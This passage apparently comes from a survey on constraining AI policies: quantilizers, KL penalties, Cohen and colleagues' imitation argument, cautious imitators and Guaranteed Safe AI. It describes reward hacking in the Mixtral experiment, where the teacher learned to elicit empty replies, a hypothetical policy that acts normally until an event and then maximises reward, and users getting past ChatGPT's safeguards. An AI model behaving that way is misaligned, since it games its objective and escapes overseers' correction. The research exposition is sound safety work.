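A designer who can't define failure may still have a trusted policy, such as the way experienced people do the job. SPIBB copies a trusted policy where data are scarce, to protect the return, whereas the methods here limit departures from it because the reward itself may leave out something important.

Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer* in 2016. It ranks the actions that the trusted policy might take by their estimated value, then picks at random from the best fraction q, weighted by how often the trusted policy takes them. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. Suppose the trusted policy is an experienced buyer who falls for a scam once in 100,000 purchases, and scams look like the best bargains. An agent that always takes the best-looking offer will fall for every scam it finds. A quantilizer with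 q = 1% will fall for one at most once in 1,000 purchases, and this limit doesn't require anyone to define a scam. But if the quantilizer chooses separately at each step, a harmful sequence of three steps can become a million times as likely.

Developers of language models usually limit the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from a base policy b:

KL(π ‖ b) = Σ π(x) ln( π(x) / b(x) )

Here x is a complete text or course of action. A policy that always does something the base policy does once in a million times has a divergence of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. If the base policy never does it, the divergence is infinite.

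The usual training method maximises the expected reward minus β times the policy's KL divergence from the base policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) shows that this is equivalent to Bayesian updating, with the base policy as the prior and the reward as evidence. The best policy multiplies the base probability of each text by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the base policy makes one text a million times less likely than another, the two become equally likely when the first text's reward is 13.8β higher.

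A language model's base policy is only an imitation of people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a learned policy can therefore stay close to the base policy and still do things people would never do. Suppose people never delete backups, but the imitation gives deletion a probability of 1% because it can't rule it out. A learned policy that deletes them 1% of the time then has zero divergence from the imitation, even though its divergence from the people is infinite.

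Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which assigns a weight to every computable rule for how people might behave, with less weight for longer descriptions. One rule is "act as usual until a certain event, then maximise reward". If the event has never happened, this rule fits the data as well as "act as usual" does. Each extra bit of description halves a rule's weight, so if this rule needs 20 more bits than "act as usual", an agent that follows it diverges from the imitator by only about 14 nats, however long the new behaviour lasts. More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

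Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument using the open language model Mixtral as both teacher and student. They trained the teacher to make the student's replies sound positive, while limiting total divergence to 10 or 20 per conversation. The teacher learned to write nothing, since an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. It used much of its divergence limit in the first few turns, after which staying silent added almost no divergence. Silences were at least as frequent in longer conversations. A per-word limit would therefore be misleading, and designers should look at the total divergence.

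A divergence of 10 corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even that share of real teachers would behave this way. The experiment doesn't show that reward-maximising policies are simple, which the theorem also requires, and the ideal imitator can't be computed. But the experiment does show how a one-time increase in divergence can let a policy change its behaviour lastingly.

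The proposed remedy is a cautious imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model in a set of plausible imitators. If three models assign an action probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the cautious imitator assigns it 0. The probabilities may then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. If the set contains the true model of the people being imitated, limiting the agent's divergence from the cautious imitator is at least as strict as applying the same limit to its divergence from those people. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the cautious imitator, and asking for help is safe only if the situation can wait.

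An imitator that gives too many actions a near-zero probability causes the opposite problem. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) reports that as the imitator's predicted variance shrinks towards zero, the penalty grows without limit and training becomes unstable. If two normal distributions have the same variance and their means differ by 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 when the variance is 0.01 and 5 when it is 0.001. When the penalty is too large, the agent can't correct even the imitator's obvious mistakes.

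### Guaranteed Safe AI

The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes making the assumptions explicit instead of relying on imitation. Its approach has three components: a *world model* that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* that defines acceptable effects, and a *verifier* that proves the system meets the specification in that model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. Baheri and Wei's shield has all three on a small scale, with the set of transition probabilities as the world model, the list of unsafe states as the specification, and robust value iteration as the verifier.

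Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give enough confidence in powerful systems. Specialists evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

The paper ranks possible specifications from level 0, no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people want in every context. A natural-language rule that a black-box AI interprets is level 2, and Hu and colleagues' judge provides roughly that. A spending limit is level 3 because it is a hand-written rule for one narrow property. The paper ranks world models in a similar way, from black-box simulators up to models proven to follow from the laws of physics. To model people, it suggests a set of possible behaviours without probabilities, which is equivalent to a bounded disturbance.

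One objection is that the world is too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can include the model's uncertainty. But even a small chance of error at each step adds up, so over a long task the guarantee can become too weak to be useful.

They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a guarantee needs a model that people can check and that is right about everything the system might do, not just about the one course of events a plan involves. Their remaining reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Bajcsy and Fisac more modestly expect the same tools to provide only statistical assurances.

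AI systems have become much better at writing machine-checked proofs since 2024, so the verifier now looks like the easiest of the three components. The specification is still a problem for general-purpose assistants. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, a designer would need a detailed model of what people do with advice. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs.
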